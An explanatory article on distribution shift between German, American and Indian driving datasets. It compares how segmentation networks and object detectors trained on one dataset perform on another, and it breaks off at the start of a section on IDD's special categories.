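# Distribution shift between structured and unstructured roads as a test of driving perception

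## What separates structured from unstructured roads, and how perception is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives afterwards. Roads are a convenient example because both the scenery and the traffic vary between countries. Suppose an object detector, a program that draws boxes around the road users in a camera image and assigns each box a category, is trained only on images from German cities. A car using this detector then drives through Hyderabad, where an autorickshaw (the three-wheeled motor taxi of Indian cities) pulls out ahead. The detector has no category for autorickshaws, so it may label this one "car", choose some other wrong category, or draw no box at all. Labelling it "car" is less dangerous than missing it, because the vehicle can still brake for an object it has mislabelled.

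Researchers test driving perception by training a model on images from orderly roads (the source data) and running it on images from Indian roads (the target data). They measure how much accuracy the model loses, or whether they can detect unfamiliar input using a number computed from the model's output.

### Structured and unstructured environments

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the India Driving Dataset, describes a structured environment by four properties: lanes and other infrastructure have clear outlines, road users fall into a few well-defined categories, objects and backgrounds vary little in appearance, and traffic keeps strictly to the rules. Unstructured environments largely lack these properties.

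On the Indian roads filmed, mud or dirt often hides the edge of the road, and cars can to some extent drive on the ground beside the road. Autorickshaws and animals share the road with cars, which vary more in age and show more wear. Pedestrians cross at arbitrary places, and many motorcycles carry several people.

The fourth property, rule-breaking, is an awkward fit for a test of perception because a single image doesn't show behaviour. It affects a vision system only indirectly, through the positions of objects. If pedestrians cross mostly at crosswalks and vehicles stay in their lanes, an object's position and surroundings help to identify it. But Varma and colleagues note that road users in their data correlate less with lanes and traffic lights.

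### Cityscapes, BDD100K and IDD

Three public datasets supply most of the material for these comparisons.

Cityscapes is the usual source of structured-road data. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded 50 cities, most of them German and the rest in neighbouring countries, with a stereo camera behind the windshield. They labelled 5,000 images pixel by pixel, which took more than an hour and a half per image, and another 20,000 coarsely. They defined 30 classes but excluded the rarest from the benchmark, leaving 19. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* marks caravans and trailers as void, and groups animals with luggage and movable trash bins under a void label called "dynamic". Evaluation ignores void labels, so a model's score does not show whether it can recognise animals, caravans or trailers.

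BDD100K is American and much larger. For it, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 100,000 40-second videos from tens of thousands of drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other regions. They drew boxes around objects in ten categories in one frame per video and labelled 10,000 images pixel by pixel. The cameras sit on dashboards, so many images contain windscreen reflections or raindrops. About half of the videos were recorded at night.

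Varma and colleagues collected the images for IDD by driving a car around Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts. The first release has 10,004 pixel-labelled images from 182 drives (the official page, IIIT Hyderabad's *Segmentation Dataset*, gives 10,003). Its 34 labels include several that Cityscapes lacks, such as autorickshaw, animal, billboard and curb. Vehicles that fit no other label, such as tractors and street carts, are labelled "vehicle fallback". Because annotators kept confusing certain labels, the dataset also offers a hierarchy that merges them in steps, from 30 categories to 26, 16 and 7. The annotators practised on Cityscapes images until their labels agreed more than 95% with the originals, which gives some assurance that "truck" or "sidewalk" means roughly the same thing in both datasets.

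IDD has since grown to 20,000 finely annotated images, scored on 26 categories, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *ICVGIP 2020 Benchmark*. A separate detection set holds 46,588 images, and Bhargava's *On Generalizing Detection Models for Unconstrained Environments* (2019) lists 15 box categories for it. The rarer categories are less trustworthy, since Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they could not define caravan or trailer precisely. *IDD-3D* (2022) added Indian traffic scenes with three-dimensional boxes for lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances.

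| | Cityscapes | BDD100K | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 50 cities, mostly in Germany | United States | Hyderabad, Bangalore and outskirts |
| Camera | Calibrated stereo pair | Drivers' dashboard cameras | One camera of a calibrated stereo pair |
| Light and weather | Daytime, no heavy rain or snow | Day and night, with rain and snow | Midday, dawn and dusk; heavy shadow, fog, dust, smog |
| Image size in pixels | 2048 × 1024 | 1280 × 720 | 1678 × 968 on average |
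| Images labelled by pixel | 5,000 finely, 20,000 coarsely | 10,000 | 10,004, later about 20,000 |
| Pixel labels | 30, of which 19 count | 40, of which 19 count | 34, in a four-level hierarchy |
| Images in the box-detection set | None in the original release | 100,000 | 46,588 |
| Box categories | None in the original release | 10 | 15 |

An experiment that compares "Germany" with "India" is comparing two image collections, including their cameras and selection rules, rather than the countries as a whole. IDD covers two cities and their surroundings, and its makers sampled frames more densely at junctions and in crowds. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided recording in heavy rain and snow, then picked their 5,000 images by hand for variety.

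Structured and unstructured roads are the ends of a scale, and every country has roads at different points on it. Yu and colleagues found few lane markings in American residential areas, where their annotators had to judge the drivable area from the surroundings. In Cityscapes, a network scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. Cordts and colleagues attribute this to the softer light of cloudy autumn days.

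The clearest evidence of differences within one country comes from an experiment on BDD100K. Yu and colleagues divided the images into daytime and non-daytime sets and trained the same kind of detector on 30,000 images from each. The detector trained on daytime images had an average precision (a score out of 100, explained below) of 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images. The detector trained on non-daytime images scored only 25.3 on non-daytime images. On this comparison, the mismatch in training accounts for less than two points of the seven-point drop, and the rest reflects harder images.

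Their second division was between city streets and other roads. Surprisingly, the detector trained on city images scored higher on the non-city images (26.5) than the detector trained on non-city images (24.3), possibly because city streets show more road users per image. A drop in score between Germany and India likewise needs to be reported alongside the score that a model trained on Indian images gets on the same Indian test images.

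### Covariate, label and semantic shift

Write x for an image, or for the patch of an image around one object, and y for the correct label. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which records how often each appearance occurs together with each label. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The first factoring combines the distribution of appearances, p(x), with the probability of each label given an appearance, p(y|x), while the second combines the frequency of each label, p(y), with the distribution of appearances for that label, p(x|y).

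In *covariate shift*, p(x) differs between source and target while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, few Cityscapes images show a truck in dust at dusk, but the right label is still "truck". Varma and colleagues show that the output of a network that scores well on Cityscapes deteriorates in heavy shadow and low light.

In *label shift*, p(y) differs while p(x | y) stays the same. Motorcycles in India are an obvious example. DatasetNinja, a site that compiles statistics on public datasets, counts 103,608 motorcycle boxes and 90,519 car boxes in IDD's detection set. In BDD100K's tracking videos, Yu and colleagues count about 13,000 motorcycle boxes and 2.6 million car boxes, or about one motorcycle box for every 200 car boxes.

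Such a change in class frequencies affects even a classifier that models each vehicle's appearance perfectly. Suppose a motorcycle is twice as likely as a car to produce a particular small blurred shape. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the shape is a motorcycle rather than a car are twice the ratio of motorcycles to cars in the dataset, which gives 1 to 100 for BDD100K and about 2.3 to 1 for IDD. The best guess for the same pixels is therefore "car" in BDD100K and "motorcycle" in IDD.

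*Semantic shift* occurs when the target contains a category for which the source has no label. An object in such a category is called an unknown object. The autorickshaw is the standard example, and another is a herd of buffaloes on the road, which Varma and colleagues photographed. Reweighting frequencies does not help, because the source's label list has no correct y for such an x.

Moving from Cityscapes or BDD100K to IDD combines all of these shifts. Dust, shadow and a different camera change p(x). Motorcycles become as common as cars, which changes p(y), and autorickshaws add a new label. The assumptions behind the definitions also fail. Indian cars show more wear, so p(x | y) changes for "car". As the blurred shape above shows, a change in class frequencies also changes p(y | x), which is fixed under pure covariate shift.

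Cityscapes' annotators label roadside soil and grass as "terrain", a class for ground not meant for driving. IDD has a "drivable fallback" label for flat ground beside the road that a car could use, even if not safely. The same muddy verge may therefore have different correct labels in the two datasets. This difference comes from the labelling rules and belongs to none of the three kinds.

Varma and colleagues found that networks lose accuracy between these datasets, but the loss alone does not identify the cause. Scoring only the labels that both datasets share removes part of the semantic shift from the score. However, the autorickshaws remain in the images and still hide cars and pedestrians.

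### Detection, segmentation and the closed label set

Most of the experiments test either detection or semantic segmentation. Detection finds individual objects and puts a box around each. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a category, such as road, sky or vehicle, but does not separate one car from the next.

Faster R-CNN is a widely used detector that works in stages, and Bhargava's version is typical. A convolutional network turns the image into maps of visual features. At each location on these maps, a second, smaller network scores fifteen candidate boxes (five sizes in three shapes) by how likely they are to contain an object. For each of the highest-scoring boxes, a final stage uses the features inside the box to assign a category and adjust the box's edges. Training reduces the sum of the errors in category and position.

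Detectors and segmentation networks of this kind have a closed label set, a fixed list of categories that the designers chose before training. The last step is usually a softmax. The network computes a raw score z for each category on the list, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(category k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all categories j)

The probabilities always sum to one. If the categories are car, truck and motorcycle, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the output is 67% car, 24% truck and 9% motorcycle. If every score were ten lower, as might happen if the object resembled none of the three, the output would be the same, because the softmax keeps only the differences between scores. "Probably a car" therefore means "more like a car than like a truck or a motorcycle", and there is no option for "none of these".

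Detectors have an extra category, "background", for candidate boxes that contain nothing on the list. It is a poor label for unfamiliar objects because ordinary training treats any object without a box in the source images as background, along with the asphalt and the trees. The detector learns to report nothing for background, which is one way an autorickshaw can be missing from the output altogether. A segmentation network with Cityscapes' 19 categories has no background category, so it must assign every pixel of the autorickshaw to one of the 19, and it may assign different parts of the vehicle to different ones.

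### Scores for known categories: IoU and average precision

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region fits the true one. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67.

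Segmentation applies the same ratio to each category's pixels over the whole test set, dividing true positives by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over categories, with equal weight for each category, however rare. Cordts and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most frequent label from the training data. It reached an IoU of 80% for road but an mIoU of only 10%, because thirteen of the nineteen categories scored zero. Within a category, large objects dominate the score because they cover more pixels, so a bus close to the camera counts far more than one in the distance.

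Average precision (AP) is the corresponding score for detection. The evaluation sorts all the detector's boxes for one category by confidence, from highest to lowest. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of that category reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and a second box on the same object counts as an error. The evaluation then goes down the list and computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far) at each box. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

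If the test images contain two animals and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are correct, wrong and correct, precision is 1 when it finds the first animal and 2/3 when it finds the second. AP is the average of these two values, 0.83, and mAP is the mean of AP over all categories.

An mAP score has to be reported with its IoU threshold. Bhargava's baseline detector, trained and tested on BDD100K, has an mAP of 45.7% at a threshold of 0.5 and 18.2% at 0.75. The box in the example above, 20 pixels off, passes at the first threshold and fails at the second. Many papers average mAP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives 22.65% for the same detector.

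Both scores are computed only for categories on the label list, so whoever runs the test decides how to treat other objects. If a network labels an autorickshaw as a car, the error counts against "car" when the evaluation includes autorickshaw pixels, but is ignored when it treats them as void, as Cityscapes does with animals.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs: AUROC and FPR95

Some experiments instead test whether a system can flag unfamiliar inputs. They divide the test inputs into in-distribution (ID) inputs, which resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which do not. They then compute an OOD score for each input, which should be higher for OOD inputs. A simple score is one minus the largest softmax probability.

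Because there are several kinds of shift, the same input can be both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. An ordinary car on a dusty Indian road is out-of-distribution by appearance but in-distribution by category. Whether a system is right to flag it depends on the definition used, so each experiment has to state which inputs it counts as out-of-distribution and whether an "input" is a pixel, an object or a whole image.

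AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes methods easy to compare, but a working system must set a threshold.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Suppose a test has 20 autorickshaws, which count as out-of-distribution, and 100 cars, which count as in-distribution. Out-of-distribution is the positive class, so the threshold must be low enough that 19 of the 20 autorickshaws score above it. If 30 of the cars also score above it, FPR95 is 30%.

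Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and the choice can change FPR95 considerably. With ID as the positive class, the threshold must instead be set so that 95 of the 100 cars pass as familiar. This requires a higher threshold, so perhaps 12 of the 20 autorickshaws now pass as well. FPR95 is then 60% for the same system and the same scores. Lower is better under either convention, but figures from different conventions are not comparable.

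AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how rare the unfamiliar inputs are, so neither measures what share of alarms would be false on a real road. If one road user in a thousand is unknown, a system that detects 95% of them at a 30% false positive rate raises more than 300 false alarms for every correct one.

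## Segmentation networks exchanged between Germany, the United States and India

Varma and colleagues tested the shift directly in the paper that introduced IDD. They trained a separate copy of one segmentation network, DRN-D-38 (a 38-layer convolutional network), on each of four datasets: Cityscapes, BDD100K, IDD and Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 25,000 street images from many kinds of camera, including smartphones. They then ran some of the copies on images from the other datasets. All the copies have the same architecture, so differences in score come mainly from the data.

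The scores cover 16 labels that all four datasets share, including road, person, car, building and sky. The table below compares each network's score on another dataset with that dataset's home score, which is the score of the copy trained on it. Measuring the drop from the home score roughly corrects for some datasets having harder test images.

| Trained on | Tested on | mIoU | Home score of the target | Loss in points |
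|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | IDD | 34 | 70 | 36 |
| IDD | Cityscapes | 49 | 76 | 27 |
| BDD100K | IDD | 32 | 70 | 38 |
| IDD | BDD100K | 44 | 60 | 16 |

All four performance losses are large, and in both pairs the network trained on Indian images loses less when tested on Western images than the network trained on Western images loses when tested on Indian ones.

### The asymmetry between directions

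A network trained on IDD scores 49 on Cityscapes, while one trained on Cityscapes scores 34 on IDD. Six points of this 15-point gap reflect the test images, because Cityscapes is easier even when each network is tested on the dataset it was trained on. The other nine points reflect a larger loss on IDD than on Cityscapes when the network comes from the other dataset.

The correction has the opposite effect for BDD100K. This dataset has the lowest home score of the three, which Varma and colleagues attribute to its night scenes and dashboard cameras. Yet the Indian-trained network loses only 16 points on it, while the American-trained network loses 38 on Indian images.

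The most likely explanation for the asymmetry is that IDD's training images are more varied than those in Cityscapes. IDD includes highways as well as dirt-edged rural roads, and cars in good condition as well as worn ones, so it covers much of what a German image contains. Varma and colleagues report the asymmetry but don't test a cause for it.

The bicycle scores give some support to this explanation. On American images, the Indian-trained network has an IoU of 44 for bicycles, twice the American-trained network's 22. It also scores slightly higher on motorcycles (34 against 32), which are rare in BDD100K. The score of a network trained on a country's own images is therefore not an upper limit, and the 16-point loss looks small partly because the American-trained network is weak on some labels.

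The asymmetry also appears in *MSeg* (2021), which merges several datasets under one reconciled list of labels. A network trained on BDD100K scores 32.3 on IDD, compared with 64.9 for one trained on IDD. The network trained on IDD scores 42.4 on BDD100K, compared with 63.4 for the one trained on BDD100K. The losses are 33 and 21 points, a smaller difference between directions than in the 2018 table.

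A network trained on Mapillary in the same experiments scores 50.6 on IDD, a loss of only 14 points. The loss in India evidently depends a great deal on the training dataset, so "trained on Western roads" is too coarse a description. Mapillary has more training images than BDD100K, and more varied ones, so these scores don't separate the effect of size from that of variety.

In *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a standard network trained on two sets of computer-generated street scenes averages 30.8 on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. Adding IDD to the training data raises the average to 51.6. This shows that much of what a network learns from Indian images carries over to Western roads. It doesn't show that Indian images are better than others, since any real photographs might have helped a network that had seen only synthetic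 ones.

### Losses on single labels

The averages hide large differences between labels. The next table gives the IoU for seven of the sixteen, with the home score in brackets.

| Label | Cityscapes network on IDD | Loss | IDD network on Cityscapes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 (73) | 43 | 74 (81) | 7 |
| Building | 32 (75) | 43 | 77 (92) | 15 |
| Car | 58 (89) | 31 | 85 (94) | 9 |
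| Sky | 68 (97) | 29 | 88 (94) | 6 |
| Bus | 19 (78) | 59 | 17 (78) | 61 |
| Sidewalk | 22 (68) | 46 | 26 (84) | 58 |
| Traffic light | 8 (38) | 30 | 21 (67) | 46 |

The network trained on Indian images (IDD) segments German pedestrians almost as well as the network trained on German images (Cityscapes) does. On Indian pedestrians, the German-trained network scores less than half as high as the Indian-trained one. Persons, buildings and cars together account for more than half of the net asymmetry in transfer between the two datasets.

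The Indian-trained network has no such advantage on buses. Each network scores below 20 on the other country's buses, as one would expect if German and Indian buses look different. For sidewalks, traffic signs and traffic lights, the Indian-trained network's score drops more than the German-trained one's, so the wider range of Indian traffic apparently doesn't help with these classes.

Varma and colleagues suggest four causes, based on looking at the output of a network that reaches 70% mIoU on Cityscapes.

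- **Road edges.** The network labels flat ground beside the road as road, even where driving there may be unsafe. The IoU for road is 72 on IDD, against 92 at home.
- **Vehicles and pedestrians.** Both vary more than in Cityscapes, which fits the losses on cars, buses and persons.
- **Billboards.** They cover many buildings and some vehicles. Even the network trained on IDD confuses billboards with buildings and traffic signs.
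- **Light and dust.** Heavy shadow, dusk, fog and smog change the appearance of everything in the image.

The scores for sky support the fourth cause. The American-trained network has an IoU of 94 for the Indian sky, only three points below the home score, while the German-trained network has 68. BDD100K covers night, rain and snow, so the German-trained network's low score probably comes from the narrow range of light in Cityscapes. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhao, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a much newer image-and-text model, whose response to the word "sky" spread to unrelated parts of the image as the scenes moved further from familiar conditions.

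Still, these four causes are after-the-fact explanations of the failures. Varma and colleagues didn't vary any one of them while holding the others fixed, so the table can't show how many of the 36 points each accounts for.

The average excludes the new categories, but an autorickshaw mislabelled as a car can still lower the score for "car". Suppose an image contains 1,000 car pixels, and the network labels 900 of them, and no other pixels, as car. The IoU is 90%. If the network also labels a 400-pixel autorickshaw as car, the IoU falls to 900 / 1,400, or 64%. The IDD network can avoid this error because it has an autorickshaw label, so the error would widen the gap between the two networks.

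Whether this happened depends on how the evaluation treated pixels with unshared labels, and Varma and colleagues do not specify that. If they ignored those pixels, the loss comes almost entirely from familiar categories in unfamiliar surroundings. If they counted them, some of the loss on cars and buildings comes from autorickshaws and billboards, though those objects would explain little of the loss on sky.

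### Five scores of exactly zero

One row of the published table looks wrong. It gives the network trained on BDD100K an IoU of 0 on IDD for sidewalk, wall, fence, traffic sign and traffic light, and no other row contains a zero. On American images the same network scores 62 on sidewalk and between 25 and 58 on the other four labels.

A mistake in matching labels could produce this pattern. Each dataset numbers its labels differently, so the evaluation must convert them to a common list before comparing them. If the entry for "sidewalk" is missing or wrong, every correctly labelled sidewalk pixel counts as an error, and the IoU is exactly zero however good the network is. Labels with correct entries can still score well, as road (83) and sky (94) do here.

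The test in the opposite direction, from IDD to BDD100K, is some evidence against a mistake in translating the labels. It needs the same two label lists and gives scores from 10 to 33 on these five labels, so a mistake would have to affect only one direction of the translation, or only one run.

The network could conceivably have failed completely on traffic lights, since IDD has few traffic-light pixels and the Cityscapes network reaches only 8 on them. It is less likely to have failed completely on sidewalks and walls, because they cover large areas and it has an IoU of 36 for Indian poles. The version that Varma and colleagues published in the proceedings of WACV, a computer-vision conference, has the same five zeros and no comment on them. The closely matching average of 32.3 in *MSeg* doesn't show whether the zeros are correct, because it covers a different list of labels.

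Excluding the labels that score zero raises the BDD100K network's mean on IDD from 32 to about 46. Its mean on BDD100K, recomputed over the same eleven remaining labels, also rises, from 70 to about 78. The loss therefore falls from 38 points to 31.

| Direction | Loss over 16 labels | Loss over the 11 labels without a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes to IDD | 36 | 35 |
| IDD to Cityscapes | 27 | 20 |
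| BDD100K to IDD | 38 | 31 |
| IDD to BDD100K | 16 | 10 |

So the asymmetry remains without the suspect labels, but the ranking of the two Western networks is the reverse of that in the published averages. On the eleven labels, the American-trained network does slightly better in India than the German-trained one (46 against 42).

### Cameras, image size, training sets and labelling rules

The experiment changes many things besides the country, most obviously the camera, especially for BDD100K. Cityscapes and IDD are a cleaner comparison because both use calibrated cameras. The loss from Cityscapes to IDD is still 36 points, so dashboard reflections can't be the main reason networks fail on Indian images.

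IDD images are also somewhat smaller than Cityscapes images, so the same car at the same distance may cover fewer pixels. In a control, Varma and colleagues shrank the correct IDD labels, enlarged them again, and scored the result as if it were a network's output. The mIoU over 26 labels was 97 at half size, 90 at one eighth and 74 at one thirty-second. Blurred outlines therefore lower the score only slightly at the size difference between the two datasets. The control doesn't measure how well a network segments objects of unfamiliar size.

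The number of training images could explain part of the asymmetry between Germany and India. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, while IDD has 6,993 in the split used in *Semantic Self-adaptation* (2022). But BDD100K has 7,000, about as many as IDD, and the asymmetry between BDD100K and IDD is larger.

Other evidence also suggests that training data's resemblance to the target matters more than its quantity. Zhao and colleagues trained the segmentation model CAT-Seg on 118,000 everyday photographs, whose labels included 17 of the 19 driving categories in the test, and it averaged 31.6 mIoU on driving datasets. When they trained it on about 3,000 Cityscapes images with only seven of the 19 categories, it averaged 49.3.

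Labelling rules are harder to rule out as a cause, because the two label lists divide the ground beside the road differently. A network that labels a muddy verge correctly under German rules can lose points under Indian ones. One would expect this difference to affect scores for sidewalk, where both networks lose heavily abroad (46 and 58 points), but Indian and German sidewalks also look different.

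The Indian-trained network has an advantage on its home test set that has little to do with road structure. Varma and colleagues kept all images from one drive together when they split IDD into training and test sets, but both sets come from the same two cities, so the same streets or shop signs may appear in both. A network trained in a third Indian city would probably lose some points on this test set too, but the experiment did not include one.

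Finally, the table gives only one score for each pair and does not show how much that score would vary if the network were trained again. A difference of two points, such as 34 against 32, therefore means little. The losses of 27 to 38 points are too large for such variation to explain.

### Scores since 2018

DRN-D-38 is an old network, so the table is best read as a historical record. Research on this problem is now usually called domain generalisation, which means training a network on source data alone so that it works on datasets it was not trained on. The adaptation methods discussed later, by contrast, use target images in training.

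*Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) appears to be the most recent direct test. It compares ways of altering training images (changing colours, adding blur or noise, rotating) so that a network learns to tolerate variation. Every network it tests on IDD is a PSPNet trained only on Cityscapes. PSPNet is a segmentation network of about the same age as DRN-D-38.

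| Way of altering the training images | mIoU on Cityscapes | mIoU on IDD |
|---|---|---|
| Simple resizing and cropping | 35.7 | 21.8 |
| AugMix | 66.7 | 29.8 |
| AutoAugment | 69.6 | 31.9 |
| RandAugment | 45.2 | 33.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 45.7 | 33.7 |
| The new method | 71.8 | 33.8 |

The best score on IDD, 33.8, is almost the same as the 34 from 2018. The label lists may differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but the scores show no sign of progress. The headline improvement of 55% is over a baseline that scores only 35.7 on Cityscapes itself.

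In this set, a network's Cityscapes score is a poor predictor of its IDD score, so it would be little help in choosing a network for Indian roads. TrivialAugment is 26 points behind the new method on Cityscapes but level with it on IDD. The best network on IDD labels about 80% of all pixels correctly, so its low mIoU comes largely from categories that cover few pixels.

*Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) includes a DeepLabV3 network trained jointly on Cityscapes and IDD. It scores 82.5 on IDD and 81.5 on Cityscapes over the 19 Cityscapes labels, with IDD's other labels ignored. Given suitable training data, the shared categories are no harder to segment in India than in Germany.

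Compared with 33.8, this suggests a gap of about 49 points. That estimate is rough because the two architectures were trained differently, and the larger number doesn't show that the gap has widened since 2018. But for conventional networks trained only on Cityscapes, essentially all of the gap remains.

Networks built on large pretrained models might do much better, but recent benchmarks mostly don't test them on IDD, the Indian dataset. The comparison table in the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary as targets. The 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues uses Cityscapes as a source and tests on BDD100K, Mapillary, a bad-weather dataset and a set of construction zones. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does test on IDD, but the task is to flag the Indian images, not to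 segment them.

Pretrained models may have improved transfer from German to American roads. Conventional methods listed in *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* score between 48 and 53 on BDD100K after training on Cityscapes. *Leveraging Depth and Language for Open-Vocabulary Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports 66.7 for the same transfer, also without American training images. This exceeds the 60 that DRN-D-38 reached in 2018 after training on BDD100K itself, although the older average covers 16 labels and the newer one covers 19.

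A comparable gain on IDD is plausible because broad pretraining should help with changes such as dust and low light, but lidar results are a reason for caution. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a dataset of laser scans from the Indian city of Bhopal, reports that the pretrained network Utonia scores 77.1 mIoU when trained and tested on SemanticKITTI, a German dataset, but 35.5 on the Bhopal scans.

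## Detection accuracy by category in German, American and Indian data

*Evaluation of Detection and Segmentation Tasks on Driving Datasets* (Singh, Rahane and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison of object detection on the same three datasets. It tests four detectors on Cityscapes, BDD100K and IDD and reports the average precision (AP) for every category at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Faster R-CNN first proposes candidate boxes, while SSD, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet predict boxes and categories directly from the image, which is faster.

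Singh and colleagues evidently trained each detector on the same dataset they tested it on. They don't say so outright, but only IDD labels autorickshaws, so a detector with an AP of 74 for autorickshaws must have been trained on IDD. *Computer Vision on Road Scenes* (Singh, 2025), a master's thesis that includes the same table, describes only the segmentation networks as trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The detection scores therefore show how well a detector can do on each category when its training data include that category.

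| Category | Cityscapes | BDD100K | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 49.9 | 62.2 | 55.9 |
| Rider | 55.9 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
| Bicycle | 47.4 | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| Motorcycle | 36.4 | 45.5 | 70.6 |
| Car | 67.0 | 79.4 | 71.0 |
| Truck | 35.2 | 61.9 | 68.4 |
| Bus | 63.7 | 61.7 | 74.1 |
| **Mean of the seven above** | **50.8** | **58.4** | **64.9** |
| Train | 40.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic light | – | 64.3 | 28.5 |
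| Traffic sign | – | 69.8 | 39.5 |
| Autorickshaw | – | – | 74.1 |
| Animal | – | – | 26.4 |
| Vehicle fallback | – | – | 10.0 |
| Caravan | – | – | 0.0 |
| Trailer | – | – | 0.0 |
| **mAP over all categories** | **49.6** | **54.3** | **42.2** |

With Faster R-CNN, IDD has the lowest mAP of the three datasets, which Singh attributes to the unstructured nature of the roads. But IDD has the highest average on the seven road-user categories that all three datasets label, excluding trains. Its low mAP comes from the other eight categories, which average only 22. Excluding the three categories that score zero would raise IDD's mAP by more than ten points, to 52.7.

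The other three detectors also score lowest on Cityscapes and highest on IDD across the seven shared categories. RetinaNet averages 52.7 on Cityscapes, 59.5 on BDD100K and 64.0 on IDD, and SSD averages 42.2, 49.9 and 55.6. YOLOv3 averages only 0.6 points higher on IDD than on BDD100K (56.9 against 56.3). All four detectors have a lower mAP on Cityscapes than on BDD100K, although the thesis calls Cityscapes the easiest of the three for detection.

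The detectors had very different amounts of training data (about 3,000 images in Cityscapes, 31,569 in IDD and 70,000 in BDD100K), so their scores don't show that Indian roads are easier. The difference in examples is extreme for motorcycles, on which IDD leads BDD100K by 25 points. *SalienDet* (2023), a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects, counts only 3,002 motorcycles in BDD100K's training images, while IDD has more than 100,000 in its training and validation images together. BDD100K does better on cars and pedestrians, of which it has many examples. The number of examples doesn't explain everything, though, since IDD also leads on bicycles despite having fewer of them.

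The ranking also depends on the method. Singh reports box scores for Mask R-CNN, a network that predicts both an outline and a box for each object. Over the same seven categories, it averages 43.3 on Cityscapes, 42.4 on IDD and 28.1 on BDD100K. BDD100K, which ranked second with Faster R-CNN, is therefore well behind the other two with Mask R-CNN.

Scores from different research groups vary even more. *Few-Shot Learning for Road Object Detection* (Majee, Agrawal and Subramanian, 2021) reports an mAP of 45.4 at a threshold of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN trained on ten IDD categories. The scores in the table above average 59.6 for the same ten categories. Differences in training or in the test images can evidently shift an average by 14 points within the same country, as much as the gap between Cityscapes and IDD on the seven shared categories.

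### Why these scores can't show a geographic shift

Singh and colleagues attribute the better results for trains in Cityscapes partly to "domain shift" (another name for distribution shift) and partly to how common trains are there. They also say that traffic lights and signs score higher in BDD100K than in IDD because of "geographic domain shift".

The training and test data come from the same dataset, so geographic shift can't explain the detector's low score of 28.5 on Indian traffic lights. Traffic lights in IDD may be harder to detect, or the detector may have had too few training examples.

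Detection accuracy can be low even when the training and test images come from the same country. After training on American images from BDD100K, three of the four detectors have an AP of exactly 0 on American trains, and YOLOv3 reaches 3.3. *SalienDet* reports that BDD100K contains only 179 trains among more than 1.8 million labelled objects, and it leaves them out of its analysis for this reason.

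Scarcity could plausibly explain the results for Indian traffic lights too. IDD has at most about 3,700 boxes for them, while BDD100K has 159,000 in its training images alone. For traffic signs, the figures are about 14,000 and 176,000. Indian signs are also small. Their average height is 51 pixels, according to DatasetNinja, and most of the images are 1,080 pixels high.

Measuring a geographic shift would require testing a BDD100K-trained detector on IDD images and comparing its score with that of a detector trained and tested on IDD, as Varma and colleagues did for segmentation.

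The thesis does include an experiment of this kind for segmentation. Singh trained three networks on each dataset and tested them on all three datasets. The scores below are for DRN, the network type that Varma and colleagues used in 2018.

| Trained on | Tested on | mIoU | Home score of the target | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | IDD | 40.3 | 74.7 | 34 |
| IDD | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 71.4 | 25 |
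| BDD100K | IDD | 46.2 | 74.7 | 29 |
| IDD | BDD100K | 41.9 | 56.3 | 14 |

The Indian-trained network again loses less accuracy in both pairs. In this experiment, the American-trained network does better on Indian data than the German-trained one. The same is true in the 2018 table if one leaves out the five labels with suspicious zeros. The label lists may differ between the two experiments, but the new scores make it more likely that the zeros were a mistake.

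*The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) introduces 26,646 images from about 2,800 traffic cameras in Bengaluru. The detector RT-DETR-X has an mAP of 0.67 on cars, buses and trucks after training on these images, compared with 0.40 when it uses weights trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. COCO also labels all three categories, so missing labels aren't the main cause of the gap. However, the Bengaluru images come from fixed surveillance cameras, and a detector trained on everyday photographs might do badly on such views in Germany too.

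### What the special categories measure

A detector trained on BDD100K has no label for any of IDD's extra categories, so they are the obvious candidates for unknown objects. These categories differ greatly in how many examples they have and how consistently they are labeled.

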